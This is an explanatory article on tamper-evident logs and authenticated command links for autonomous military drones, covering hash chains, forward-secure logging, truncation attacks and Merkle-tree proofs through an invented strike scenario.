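# Tamper-Evident Logs and Authenticated Command Links in Autonomous Military Systems

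## Uncrewed weapons, their command links and their records

An uncrewed vehicle is an aircraft, ground vehicle or vessel with no one aboard. A person steers it remotely, its own software steers it, or the two share control. Armed forces use such vehicles to scout, watch and attack, and are preparing for many more. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon plans to bring the US military's scattered drone programmes under one new command, with an initial capability due by 1 October 2027.

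After an attack by a crewed aircraft, investigators can question someone who was there. With an uncrewed aircraft, the person who gave the order sat at a console, perhaps far away, and may have seen the target only as a shape on a screen, labelled by software. Most of the evidence about such an attack is therefore data: the orders sent by radio, the sensor readings sent back, and the files in which several computers recorded both. Anyone with the right access can alter ordinary computer files without leaving a visible trace.

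Two techniques address that weakness. A tamper-evident log is a record built to make later changes detectable. An authenticated command link is a data connection that lets a vehicle check that an order is genuine, recent and from someone entitled to give it. Explaining how these techniques work is easier than determining how much they can establish about an attack and the people responsible for it.

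### Vehicle, station and link

An operator controls the vehicle from a control station, which consists of a console and computers. The command link carries orders to the vehicle and status reports back. Many commercial drones send these messages in a format called MAVLink, which in its basic form neither encrypts them nor checks where they came from. Armies buy these drones because they are cheap and quick to obtain, and so acquire the same weakness.

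Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro (2025) built a protective layer for such drones, described in *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs*. When the operator gives an order in an ordinary flight-planning program, such as an order to turn back, the program produces a MAVLink message. A small extra program at the station intercepts the message, adds the time and a check value, and sends the bundle by radio. A matching program on the vehicle verifies the bundle, removes the added data and passes the original message to the flight controller. Status reports travel the same way in the opposite direction. An officer at a tactical commander's terminal decides which station may control which vehicle and can transfer control during a mission.

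Military radio can be much slower than Wi-Fi. Rebolo and colleagues measured an average round trip of about 5.5 milliseconds over Wi-Fi. Over tactical radios, the round trip took between 839 and 968 milliseconds, the delay varied by 55 to 780 milliseconds, and the channel carried only 3.8 to 5.0 kilobits a second. Their prototype used four computers to represent the whole network, including one for the vehicle, and the trials of the full chain still used Wi-Fi for the last hop to the vehicle. A real long-range link might perform better or worse, but any link delays both the operator's view of the vehicle and the vehicle's response to orders.

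Each of these machines can keep its own log. The flight controller can record what it sensed and did, the station can record what it displayed and sent, and the commander's terminal can record who had permission to do what. These logs disagree even when no one has tampered with them, because clocks drift, messages arrive late or never, and memory fills up. An investigator has to distinguish these ordinary discrepancies from signs of tampering.

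### What software takes over

The steps of an attack, which soldiers call the kill chain, are detecting an object, tracking it, identifying it, selecting it as a target, choosing when to fire and guiding the weapon. Software can carry out any of these steps.

The US Department of Defense distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by whether an operator must select the target. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Software may still find and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer the munition. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. The directive calls an autonomous system operator-supervised if it lets a person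 watch and intervene. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the official terms with the phrases in common use.

| Common phrase | US term | Who selects the target | The person's part after activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Semi-autonomous | The operator | Selects the target or specific target group |
| Human on the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | Software | Can watch and halt the attack |
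| Human out of the loop | Autonomous | Software | None required |

This wording dates from January 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. There is no settled international definition. A UN group of governmental experts (the GGE on LAWS) has provisionally described a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Under the group's draft, *Rolling text* (2025), a weapon still fits this description if a person has set the parameters of the target beforehand. States agreed in November 2026 to work on a possible accord until 2028, without committing to binding rules, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

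These labels are of limited use in reconstructing an attack because they describe a type of weapon, and the same weapon can work in several ways. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each target. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) notes that a loitering munition, which circles until it has a target and then dives into it, may even change mode according to the mission. The label "semi-autonomous" in a weapon's manual is therefore weak evidence that a person selected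 the target in a particular attack.

A 2021 UN report described the possible autonomous use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish strike drone, against retreating forces in Libya. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted without an operator. The manufacturer disputes this and says its strikes are fully the work of a human operator. Wreckage would look much the same in either case, but a trustworthy log of the drone's mode, the state of its link and the operator's inputs would provide direct evidence.

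Such a log may not survive the attack, or may be stored away from the weapon. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final targets, but according to Just Security the drones could adjust their flight after losing the radio signal and detonated on impact. When the link fails in such an attack, the only first-hand record of the last seconds is aboard a drone that then explodes. In other cases the important software runs far from the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software-run kill chain as a weapon system, and on that view the decisive log entry might be on a server that no one would consider part of the drone. Directive 3000.09 calls for anti-tamper mechanisms and for data sources that the relevant personnel can audit, but it does not cover unarmed platforms, although an unarmed scout may supply the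 information on which an attack is based.

### Hashes, codes and signatures

A hash is a short fixed-length value computed from data, which in practice changes if any bit of the data changes. The common hash function SHA-256 turns "hello" into a value that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Computing a hash requires no secret, so it is easy to check a file against an earlier hash, but someone who alters the file can also compute a new hash for it. Comparing hashes therefore reveals the change only if the forger can't replace the old hash.

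A message authentication code (MAC) uses a secret key *K* shared by sender and receiver. The sender attaches to each message *m* the tag *t* = MAC(*K*, *m*). When a station sends "abort" with its tag, the vehicle recomputes the tag from the message and its own copy of *K*, and obeys only if the two tags match. An enemy without *K* cannot produce the right tag, so the vehicle can verify that the station sent the order. The tag proves little to a third party, however, because the vehicle also holds *K* and could have made the tag itself.

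A digital signature removes that ambiguity by using two keys. One party holds a private key and signs with it, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. For example, an investigator can use a commander's public key to verify a signed tasking order years later.

Signatures provide stronger evidence than MACs, but they are longer. Rebolo and colleagues attach a 16-byte MAC to each message and reserve signatures for the certificates that identify each machine, the credentials that grant permissions and the lists that cancel them. At the speeds they measured on tactical radio, a 16-byte MAC occupies the channel for roughly 30 milliseconds, while a 64-byte signature, the usual size for their signing method, would take more than 100. Their choice suits a vehicle that must decide quickly whether to obey, but it suits a later inquiry less well because the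 individual order to fire carries only a MAC, which either end could have made.

Encryption provides secrecy, meaning that outsiders cannot read a message. Integrity means that the message has not changed on the way, and authenticity means that it comes from the party it appears to come from. Encryption alone does not guarantee either of these. With some ciphers, an enemy who flips one bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit in the decrypted message, without having read either. A signed order can also be sent in plain text and still resist alteration. Rebolo and colleagues leave secrecy to the radio's own encryption and use a message authentication code (MAC) for integrity and authenticity. They also assume that the underlying mathematics is sound, as practically every design of this kind does.

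### An invented engagement

A hypothetical attack will serve as the test case throughout. An armed drone is searching a road under a commander's order. Its software is allowed to find and classify vehicles, but an operator must approve each attack, so in US terms the weapon is semi-autonomous. The drone strikes a truck, and headquarters later receives a report that the truck was civilian.

| Time | Event | Where |
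|---|---|---|
| Before the search | Commander issues the tasking order | Commander's terminal |
| Before 14:02:10.0 | Sensor detects a vehicle | Drone |
| Before 14:02:10.0 | Software classifies it as a military truck | Drone |
| Before 14:02:10.0 | Picture and label appear before the operator | Control station |
| 14:02:10.0 | Operator approves the attack | Control station |
| 14:02:11.5 | Operator sends an abort | Control station |
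| 14:02:12.0 | Drone releases its weapon | Drone |
| 14:02:12.4 | The abort arrives | Drone |

The operator sent the abort 0.5 seconds before the release, and it arrived 0.4 seconds after the release, a delay of 0.9 seconds. Rebolo and colleagues tested tactical radios on which a typical one-way trip takes a little under half a second, assuming equal delay in both directions. This abort took longer than that, but its delay was well within the fluctuations they recorded. The station's log correctly shows that the abort was sent before the release, and the drone's log correctly shows that it was received afterward.

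Changing one timestamp by about half a second would shift the blame from a slow radio to the operator, or to the software and the people who built it. If the log showed that the operator sent the abort at 14:02:12.1 instead of 14:02:11.5, the operator would seem to have decided to abort only after the weapon was released. If it showed that the abort arrived at 14:02:11.9 instead of 14:02:12.4, the drone would seem to have fired after receiving it.

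### Who might falsify a record or a command

Rebolo and colleagues assume an enemy who can listen to everything on the radio channel and can inject, drop, reorder or delay messages. In the invented engagement, such an enemy might try to send a false approval. A MAC defeats the attempt because the enemy lacks the key, but it does not make the real abort arrive sooner. Jamming the channel for a second would produce the same sequence of events as an accidental delay, and the drone's list of received commands might look identical in both cases.

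An enemy who captures a vehicle may extract its logs, credentials and keys, including the shared MAC key and any private key the drone uses to sign its log entries. The commander's private key was never aboard, so the captor still cannot forge a new tasking order. Rebolo and colleagues respond to a capture by revoking the vehicle's certificates and credentials, which shuts it out of the network but does not protect the log entries already in its memory. A drone could also wipe its memory when it comes down, which would keep the keys from the captor but would also deprive investigators of the log.

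*An insider*, such as an operator, technician or officer, has legitimate access. Encryption and MACs do not stop an insider, whose commands pass every cryptographic check. Rebolo and colleagues note that a secure radio cannot stop a captured or misbehaving control station from issuing unauthorised commands, and they add permissions that limit what each station may order. Those limits would stop a station with only viewing rights from releasing a weapon, but they would not stop an operator with firing rights from firing at the wrong truck or later falsifying the time of an abort in the station's log.

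*The state that owns the system* controls the vehicles, the stations and the office that issues the keys. It can rewrite all the logs so that they match, and sign the new versions with real keys. A tamper-resistant casing is useful against a captor but does little to stop an owner with the maintenance tools. The design by Rebolo and colleagues assumes that the certificate authority and the senior tactical commander are secure. That is reasonable for an army worried about its enemies, but it doesn't help an outsider who suspects the army. The UN group's draft would require states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents, but in an internal investigation the state holds all the evidence. Someone outside the state's control can catch it rewriting its records only if they already hold something to compare them with, such as an earlier hash of the log.

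An investigator who receives the logs of the hypothetical engagement therefore needs to establish whether any entries were altered or are missing, and whether the approval and the abort came from the control station. The investigator also needs to find out who was at the console and whether that person was authorized to order this attack. These questions must be answered before anyone can assess the responsibility of the operator, the commander, the makers of the classification software and the state.

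## Tamper evidence: making a changed log detectable

An investigator who asks whether anyone altered the logs of the invented engagement may hear that the logs are "immutable". People use that word for three different properties, which offer very different levels of protection.

### What "immutable" can mean

Data are tamper-evident if any change to them leaves a mismatch that a later check reveals. Write-once discs and paper printouts instead prevent rewriting. An intruder who takes over the computer cannot alter what it has already recorded on them, although a person can still break the disc or burn the paper. If data are protected only by a password or a locked building, anyone who gets past that barrier can rewrite them without a trace.

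Cryptography alone can provide only tamper evidence. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) points out that no cryptographic method can stop someone from deleting log entries. Cryptography can guarantee that a checker will notice the deletion, provided the machine holding the log eventually communicates with a trusted one.

*Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal, 2026) calls logs on a blockchain "immutable". In a blockchain, many computers hold copies of the log and must agree on each addition. Hashes make a change to any one copy detectable, and the number of copies makes it hard to change them all. That difficulty depends on who runs the computers, so a blockchain run entirely by one defence ministry gives little protection against tampering by that ministry.

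### A chain of hashes

The simplest tamper-evident log stores a hash beside each entry and computes it from the entry and the previous hash together:

*hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ₋₁* ‖ *entryᵢ*)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and *h₀* is a fixed starting value. Suppose the control station's log of the invented engagement contains four entries.

| Entry | Event | Hash beside it |
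|---|---|---|
| 1 | Picture and label appear before the operator | *h₁* = H(*h₀* ‖ *entry₁*) |
| 2 | 14:02:10.0, operator approves the attack | *h₂* = H(*h₁* ‖ *entry₂*) |
| 3 | 14:02:11.5, operator sends an abort | *h₃* = H(*h₂* ‖ *entry₃*) |
| 4 | Drone's report of the weapon release arrives | *h₄* = H(*h₃* ‖ *entry₄*) |

If someone edits entry 2 to name a different operator, a checker who hashes *h₁* with the edited entry no longer gets *h₂*, and the check fails. The forger can replace *h₂* with the new value, but the station computed *h₃* from the old *h₂*, so the check then fails at entry 3. Repairing entry 3 makes it fail at entry 4. Swapping the approval and the abort, or removing either from the middle of the log, breaks the chain in the same way. The last hash therefore commits its holder to the content and order of the whole log. It is only 32 bytes long, and the slow tactical radios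 that Rebolo and colleagues tested could carry it in 50 to 70 milliseconds.

The scheme needs a strict rule for turning an event into bytes. Many programs store events as JSON, a text format in which the same event can have its fields in a different order or its numbers written differently. Either difference would change the hash and raise a false alarm. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) avoids this by using a format that permits exactly one byte sequence for each event. The recorder logs the actions of AI software agents. It combines a hash chain with Merkle trees, which let a checker verify one entry without the rest, and publishes occasional summary hashes on a blockchain. The full system added a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and it detected every edit, deletion and reordering in the paper's tests. This result shows that the program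 works as intended, but a few hundred test edits would be little evidence of the scheme's strength, which comes from the hash function.

Because hashing requires no secret, the station's owner can edit the approval, recompute *h₂*, *h₃* and *h₄* in well under a second, and hand over a chain that passes every check. This fails only if an outside witness kept one of the old hashes or the computation also requires something the owner no longer has.

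### Keys that the logger erases

The logger could attach a MAC to every hash, but whoever captured the machine would capture the key too. Schneier and Kelsey's answer is to change the key after every entry and destroy the old one. With some details left out, the method works as follows:

1. Before the mission, the drone and a trusted machine at headquarters share a secret key *K₁*.
2. When the drone writes entry *i*, it computes the hash *hᵢ* as before and adds the tag *tᵢ* = MAC(*Kᵢ*, *hᵢ*).
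3. The drone computes the next key, *Kᵢ₊₁* = H(*Kᵢ*), and overwrites *Kᵢ*.

Anyone with a key can compute the later keys but cannot reverse the hash function to recover the earlier ones. Headquarters still has *K₁*, so it can derive the whole series and check every tag. In the full scheme, the drone also encrypts each entry under a key derived from *Kᵢ*, so a captor cannot read the old entries. This also allows headquarters to let an auditor read selected entries without letting the auditor change them.

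The resulting property, forward security, protects each entry from the moment its key is replaced. Suppose that a captor takes control after the drone has written entry *n* and replaced *Kₙ* with *Kₙ₊₁*. The captor cannot produce a valid tag for an altered version of any entry from 1 to *n*. If the captor takes control while *Kₙ* is still in memory, entry *n* is unprotected as well. There is no guarantee from entry *n* + 1 onward, because the captor has the keys and can make the machine record anything.

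*Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001), written at about the same time, addresses the same problem with a log scheme that changes the key at the end of a fixed period. The scheme numbers the entries within each period and ends the period with an entry that gives their total. Changing the key with every entry would stop a captor from rewriting any existing entry. Bellare and Yee's scheme requires fewer key changes but leaves everything since the last change exposed. If the periods lasted a minute, a captor who seized the drone at 14:02:40 could rewrite everything since 14:02:00, including the approval, the release and the abort.

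Both designs depend on old keys being completely erased. Flash storage often writes a new value to a fresh location and leaves the old one in place for a while, so a captor might recover a series of keys from a drone that stored them there. The keys should exist only in working memory.

Forward security protects the entries written before an intruder takes control, but it does not show when that happened. Schneier and Kelsey admit that this makes the guarantee hard to interpret, because investigators seldom know the time of the takeover. An intruder can leave the old entries alone, let the machine keep logging normally, and stage a visible break-in hours later. The log would then seem trustworthy up to the staged break-in, although the intruder had been writing it for hours.

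In the invented engagement, key erasure would protect the log from an enemy who shot down the drone at 14:10 or a technician who broke into the station's computer that evening. Neither could change the abort's recorded arrival time from 14:02:12.4 to 14:02:11.9 undetected. But a technician who had altered the station's software before the search began could make it record a false time with a valid tag. Headquarters, which holds *K₁*, could derive every key and rewrite the entire log. Schneier and Kelsey assume that the machine holding the first key is trusted, so their scheme does not protect an outsider against the state.

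Digital signatures reduce this dependence on headquarters. *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (Ma and Tsudik, 2008) describes a logging machine that creates its own first private key and registers the matching public key with a certificate authority. The machine then repeatedly updates the private key, erasing each old version, so headquarters doesn't need to hold a secret that could forge the log. Signing was slow, taking about 6, 12 and 30 milliseconds per entry for the three signature methods tested on a 1.73 GHz laptop. A state could also program the drone to keep a copy of the first key, so an outsider would have to trust the drone's programmers instead of the people who store the keys.

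Ma and Tsudik found that a verifier who checks only the newest tag can miss a change to an earlier entry. Schneier and Kelsey allow this shortcut, in which the verifier recomputes the hash chain and asks the trusted machine to confirm only the newest tag, on the reasoning that a valid tag on the last hash covers everything before it. Suppose an intruder breaks into the station after the attack, changes the recorded time of the abort, recomputes the hashes and lets the station write a few more entries with its current key. The newest tag is now genuine and fits the altered chain. The old tag beside the abort no longer fits, but a verifier who takes the shortcut never checks it and would report the log as sound.

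Ordinary logging software already uses parts of these designs. FOSDEM's *Secure logging with syslog-ng* describes an extension to the logging program syslog-ng. The extension encrypts and authenticates each record with a key used only once, and protects the whole archive with a MAC.

### Deleting the newest entries

An intruder at the control station might delete entries 3 and 4 and leave the rest unchanged. The remaining log would contain the picture, the label and the approval, with correct hashes and tags. It would be identical to the log as it stood just after 14:02:10.0, and would suggest that the operator approved the attack and never tried to stop it. The intruder needs no key for this. Ma and Tsudik call the deletion of a run of entries at the end of a log a truncation attack, and they found that it could go unnoticed under the schemes of Schneier and Kelsey and of Bellare and Yee.

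Schneier and Kelsey offer a partial defence against truncation. When a mission ends normally, the logger writes a closing entry and erases its last key. An intruder who cuts the log after entry 2 cannot add a closing entry in third place, because the logger has already erased *K₃*. If the station goes on logging, its next entry will use a later key and expose the gap. A missing closing entry is therefore suspicious if the machine had time to write one. A drone that crashes or explodes does not have time, so its log stops abruptly, just like one that somebody has cut short. To tell them apart, headquarters would need to know how many entries to expect, which it cannot know when the logger writes entries only as events occur.

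Ma and Tsudik's remedy is to keep one running tag for the whole log. After each entry, the logger computes

*μᵢ* = H(*μᵢ₋₁* ‖ MAC(*Kᵢ*, *entryᵢ*))

and then erases the previous running tag, the individual MAC and the key. After entry 4 only *μ₄* exists. An intruder who wants to present a log of two entries needs *μ₂*. The logger has overwritten it, the hash function does not allow anyone to work back to it from *μ₄*, and recomputing it would take the erased keys *K₁* and *K₂*. The intruder can delete the running tag too, but a log without one is plainly damaged. The logger also commits itself to a starting entry in its first exchange with headquarters, so nobody can later delete everything and pretend that no log ever existed.

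A running tag also saves space. Ma and Tsudik put the overhead of the older design at 512 bits or more per entry, whereas their MAC version stores two tags for the entire log, one for everyday verifiers and one for headquarters. However, a failed check shows only that something in the log changed, so one damaged bit in an unimportant sensor reading would cast doubt on the approval and the abort too. Storing the running tag at intervals would narrow the search, but if the logger stored *μ₂* in readable form, an intruder could delete everything after entry 2 and restore *μ₂* as the latest tag.

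### Nitro

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a logging system for Linux computers that stores intermediate tags in encrypted form. Nitro records system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs use system calls to open files, start other programs and send data over a network, so a list of these calls helps investigators reconstruct a break-in.

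Zhao and colleagues consider an intruder who starts with limited access and then gains full control of the machine. The intruder wants to erase the log entries for the system calls that led to the takeover, both in memory and on disk. Nitro's guarantee assumes that the auditor and the logger share a short secret at the start, that nobody can recover a value after the logger has overwritten it, and that the kernel's secrets stay hidden until the intruder gains full control. It also assumes that the logs go periodically to a separate, trusted machine, and that the logger has just enough time to compute a tag between the incriminating event and the takeover.

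That last assumption addresses a weakness in older systems. *Logging to the Danger Zone* (Paccagnella, Liao et al., 2020) showed that log entries often wait in a memory buffer before the logger protects them, and that a fast intruder can remove them during the wait. Its system, KennyLoggings, closes this gap by computing a MAC inside the kernel as soon as the event occurs. *Faster Yet Safer* (Hoang, Wu and Yuan, 2022) reported that the attack broke every other secure logging system it considered. KennyLoggings is still open to truncation because it stores readable tags. QuickLog2, the system introduced in *Faster Yet Safer*, is faster than KennyLoggings and combines the tags of a whole batch into one. It stores no intermediate tags, so a failed check does not show where the log was changed.

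Zhao and colleagues define their security goal, forward authenticity, as a game against an attacker. The attacker first chooses a list of *q* log entries. The system tags them and gives the attacker the final tag, all the encrypted intermediate tags, and the current key and secret state. The attacker must then produce a list of entries and a final tag for it. The attacker wins if the auditor would accept the tag and the list either has fewer than *q* entries or differs from the original somewhere in the first *q*. Only adding entries after those does not count as a win, since an intruder who controls the machine can always do that. A system has forward authenticity if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. KennyLoggings does not have forward authenticity, because the attacker can submit just the first few entries with their readable tag.

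Nitro passes it with a short computation. From its current secret state it derives a new state, a new key and a random-looking mask, and then overwrites the old state and key. The running tag changes with each entry:

*Tᵢ* = *Tᵢ₋₁* ⊕ MAC(*Kᵢ*, *entryᵢ*)

The sign ⊕ stands for XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. XOR gives the same result in any order, but every entry has its own key, so moving an entry still changes the result. When Nitro saves an intermediate tag, it stores *Tᵢ* ⊕ *Xᵢ*, where *Xᵢ* is the mask. The state that produced the mask is gone by then, so an intruder cannot unmask an old tag and reuse it.

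According to the proof, the attacker's chance of winning is at most the chance of breaking the underlying keyed functions plus 2⁻ᵗ for a tag of *t* bits. Nitro's tags have 64 bits, so a blind guess succeeds about once in 18 billion billion attempts. Nitro keeps a separate running tag for each processor core, which makes the bound 36 times weaker on the 36-core test machine, but this hardly matters in practice.

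The saved tags also let an auditor salvage part of a damaged log. Suppose the station had used this scheme and saved a masked tag after entry 2, and someone later changed the time of the abort in entry 3. When the auditor recomputes the tags from the starting secret, the masked tag after entry 2 matches but the final tag does not. The picture, the label and the approval are therefore original, and the investigation can still use the approval as evidence. The alteration is in entry 3 or 4, so the investigation cannot rely on the record of the abort.

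Only entries that still exist can be salvaged, and an intruder with full control can wipe every entry that has not yet left the machine. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest pairing their system with write-once storage hardware. The auditor who holds the starting secret can also forge the log, as headquarters can in Schneier and Kelsey's scheme.

### Entries lost under load

Even without an attacker, a logger can lose evidence when events arrive faster than it can process them, because it must either discard entries or make programs wait. Zhao and colleagues measured the share of entries discarded on seven demanding workloads, running 16 threads at once and repeating each test 30 times. They compared Nitro with QuickLog2, with eAudit, a fast logger that has no tamper evidence, and with a version of eAudit to which they added Nitro's cryptography. Four of the workloads show the pattern.

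| Workload | QuickLog2 | eAudit | eAudit with cryptography | Nitro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated mail server | 93.9% | 1.9% | 35.7% | 0.4% |
| Listing file names | 98.0% | 2.7% | 48.9% | 1.9% |
| Constant reading and writing | 98.0% | 4.9% | 52.1% | 2.2% |
| Compiling the Linux kernel | 30.9% | 0.0% | 9.8% | 0.0% |

The losses of 31% to 98% that the paper's introduction attributes to earlier systems in general are figures for QuickLog2 only. Zhao and colleagues did not run KennyLoggings, because QuickLog2 had already outperformed it. They trace most of QuickLog2's losses to Auditd, the standard Linux logger it is built on, which discards entries under heavy load. The results for eAudit support their broader point that adding cryptography to an existing logger can severely degrade it. With the same cryptography, eAudit lost up to half the data, while Nitro lost about 2% at most.

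If a logger drops an entry after including it in the running tag, a later check of the log fails just as it would after a deliberate deletion. But if the logger drops the entry before updating the tag, the check succeeds and does not reveal the gap, even if most events are missing from the log.

Nitro also has much lower overhead, the extra processor time that logging adds. Zhao and colleagues report a 10- to 25-fold reduction under stress and a 2- to 10-fold reduction on everyday software such as a web browser and a web server. The programs themselves speed up by less. If a task takes one second and logging adds two more, a tenfold cut in overhead reduces the total from 3 seconds to 1.2, which makes the task 2.5 times as fast. QuickLog2, the baseline for the comparison, had an overhead of between 16% and 895%.

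Part of the improvement comes from smaller entries. In the mail server test, entries averaged 850 bytes in Auditd and 24 in Nitro, so Nitro had far less data to authenticate and move. Letting every processor core tag its own entries explained between 52% and 80% of the variation in running time among the designs that Zhao and colleagues compared. Better timing of transfers between buffers reduced losses the most.

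Nitro also needs only about 1.2 kilobytes of secret keys and state for 36 cores, whereas KennyLoggings prepares about 3.2 megabytes of keys in advance. Having less secret data gives an intruder less to discover indirectly, such as by measuring how long memory accesses take.

Nitro keeps losses and overhead low partly by letting programs keep running while finished entries wait in memory. NoDrop, a logger that relies on special processor features, instead holds a program back until the program's entries are safe. By design it loses nothing, but its overhead was on average more than ten times Nitro's. On a server the delay costs money, but on an armed drone it could hold up the software that processes an abort. A discarded entry, however, could remove the evidence that an abort arrived.

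### From a server to a flight computer

Zhao and colleagues ran their main tests on virtual machines with 36 logical cores and 300 gigabytes of memory. The tests show that Nitro's kind of protection does not have to be slow or lose most of the data, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would perform on a drone.

The flight controller of a small drone is often a microcontroller that has about a megabyte of memory and does not run Linux. Nitro could not run on such a controller because it reserves about 65 megabytes in the kernel, uses roughly 345 megabytes outside it, and depends on eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, checked programs inside the kernel. It might run on the separate computer that many drones carry for image processing, but it would probably gain less from tagging entries in parallel if that computer had only a few cores. The cryptographic method is lightweight,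 and its secret for a single core is 32 bytes. Engineers could therefore write a version for a microcontroller, but they would have to measure its performance again.

They would also need to measure the longest time that logging holds up the control software while the sensors, the radio and the image classifier are all busy. The server tests do not report this. Average processor time matters most on a server, but a flight controller has to finish its calculations every few milliseconds, so one long delay can matter more than a good average.

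Buffering can also cause entries to be lost. In the configuration Zhao and colleagues chose, entries move from each core's buffer to a shared one every 200 milliseconds and leave the kernel once a second. An entry can therefore stay in memory for more than a second before it reaches permanent storage. Tampering during that time would still be detectable, but a power failure would erase the entry. In the invented engagement, the release and the arrival of the abort are 0.4 seconds apart. If the drone were a munition that exploded on impact half a second later, this configuration could lose both entries.

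The logs would also have to record different events. A list of system calls might show that a program sent 60 bytes to the radio at 14:02:11.5, but not that those bytes were an abort. The station and the drone would need to log commands, approvals, classifications and changes of mode as separate events, and protect those entries in the same way. They should also be careful not to lose evidence when saving space. A variant called Nitro-R discards an entry if the same program made an identical call less than a second before. Under a similar rule for commands, an operator who pressed the abort button three times in a second might leave a single entry, and an investigator would miss a sign of urgency. Zhao and colleagues recommend the full version for government facilities and critical infrastructure.

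Measurements from smaller devices are more relevant but leave large gaps. *EmLog* (2017) describes a logger for mobile and embedded devices that runs in a protected area of an ARM processor, separate from the main operating system. It handled up to 625 entries a second, and the protected logs took up five times as much space as the raw ones. That rate is ample for commands and approvals, since an attack produces only a handful, but too low for a flight controller that records each of several sensors hundreds of times a second, unless the logger bundles many readings into one entry. The design defends against software and network attacks, which leaves open how well it would withstand a captor who can examine the drone in a laboratory.

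Yağız and colleagues designed a newer Merkle-tree system for small connected devices with little memory, but they tested it on a single workstation with artificial logs. They report that it processed more than 130,000 entries a second there, using less than 5 megabytes of memory. Their account is also a warning about benchmarks in this field. An earlier version of their code counted each detected alteration twice and produced accuracy scores above 100%, and they found the error only when they audited the code.

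Sending every entry to headquarters immediately would avoid much of this difficulty. Schneier and Kelsey note that their scheme is unnecessary where a fast, reliable connection is always available, because the trusted machine can store each entry as it arrives. But on the tactical radios that Rebolo and colleagues measured, one 512-byte record, the size that the Agent Flight Recorder adds, would occupy the whole channel for about a second, and an abort command sent during that time would have to wait.

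## Completeness: showing that nothing is missing or replaced

A log is complete if it contains every event that it should. This is hardest to enforce against the log's owner. Suppose the state in the invented engagement wants to hide the abort. It controls the station, holds every key, and can produce a log in which the release directly follows the approval, with correct hashes, tags and signatures. It can also keep both versions, showing the log with the abort to an investigator who asks whether the operator behaved properly and the log without it to one who asks whether the army bought a radio that was too slow.

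Cryptographers call it equivocation when the owner of a log shows different versions to different people. Hash chains and forward security do not expose it, because an owner who kept the first key can make each version internally consistent. Signatures do not expose it either, because the owner can sign every version with the same key. Investigators can detect it only by comparing their copies, or by checking each copy against something the owner handed over earlier and can't take back.

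### Proofs from a Merkle tree

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, designed a log for the case in which nobody trusts the machine that keeps it. Clients send events to the machine, which signs and publishes a commitment after each one. The commitment is a single hash that binds the machine to the log's full contents up to that point. Auditors collect the commitments and can demand proofs. A membership proof shows that a particular entry is in the log covered by a commitment. An incremental proof shows that a later commitment preserves everything an earlier one covered.

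The best-known logs of this kind protect the web. Browsers use certificates to confirm a website's key. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies public logs in which anyone can look for false certificates. It calls the two proofs the inclusion proof and the consistency proof.

Both designs arrange the entries as the leaves of a Merkle tree, a binary tree of hashes. For the control station's four entries (picture, approval, abort, report of the release), the web standard gives this calculation:

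*a* = H(0 ‖ *entry₁*), *b* = H(0 ‖ *entry₂*), *c* = H(0 ‖ *entry₃*), *d* = H(0 ‖ *entry₄*)

*g* = H(1 ‖ *a* ‖ *b*), *h* = H(1 ‖ *c* ‖ *d*)

*root* = H(1 ‖ *g* ‖ *h*)

The single bytes 0 and 1 distinguish entries from inner nodes, so nobody can pass off the pair *c* ‖ *d* as an entry.

An investigator who holds only the root can check that the abort, entry 3, is in the log with two further hashes, *d* and *g*. The investigator hashes entry 3 to get *c*, combines *c* with *d* to get *h*, combines *g* with *h*, and compares the result with the root. If they match, the abort is in the log. The investigator does not need to see the approval or any other entry.

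Suppose an outsider received the root H(1 ‖ *g* ‖ *c*) just after the abort, when the log had three entries. After the fourth entry, the station sends a new root together with *c*, *d* and *g*. The outsider uses *g* and *c* to recompute the old root, and all three hashes to recompute the new one. If the station had dropped the abort in the meantime, it could not find hashes that pass both checks without breaking the hash function.

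The proofs stay short because doubling the log adds only one level to the tree. A million entries fit in 20 levels (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), so an inclusion proof takes at most 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes, and a consistency proof at most 21, or 672 bytes. The tactical radios that Rebolo and colleagues measured could send either proof in 1.0 to 1.4 seconds. With a plain hash chain, proving that the last hash covers a randomly chosen entry requires every item after that entry, which is half a million items on average. Even at 32 bytes each, these total 16 megabytes and would occupy the same radios for at least seven hours. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach give proof sizes of 3 kilobytes with a tree and 800 megabytes with a hash chain. Their prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 when the signing ran elsewhere.

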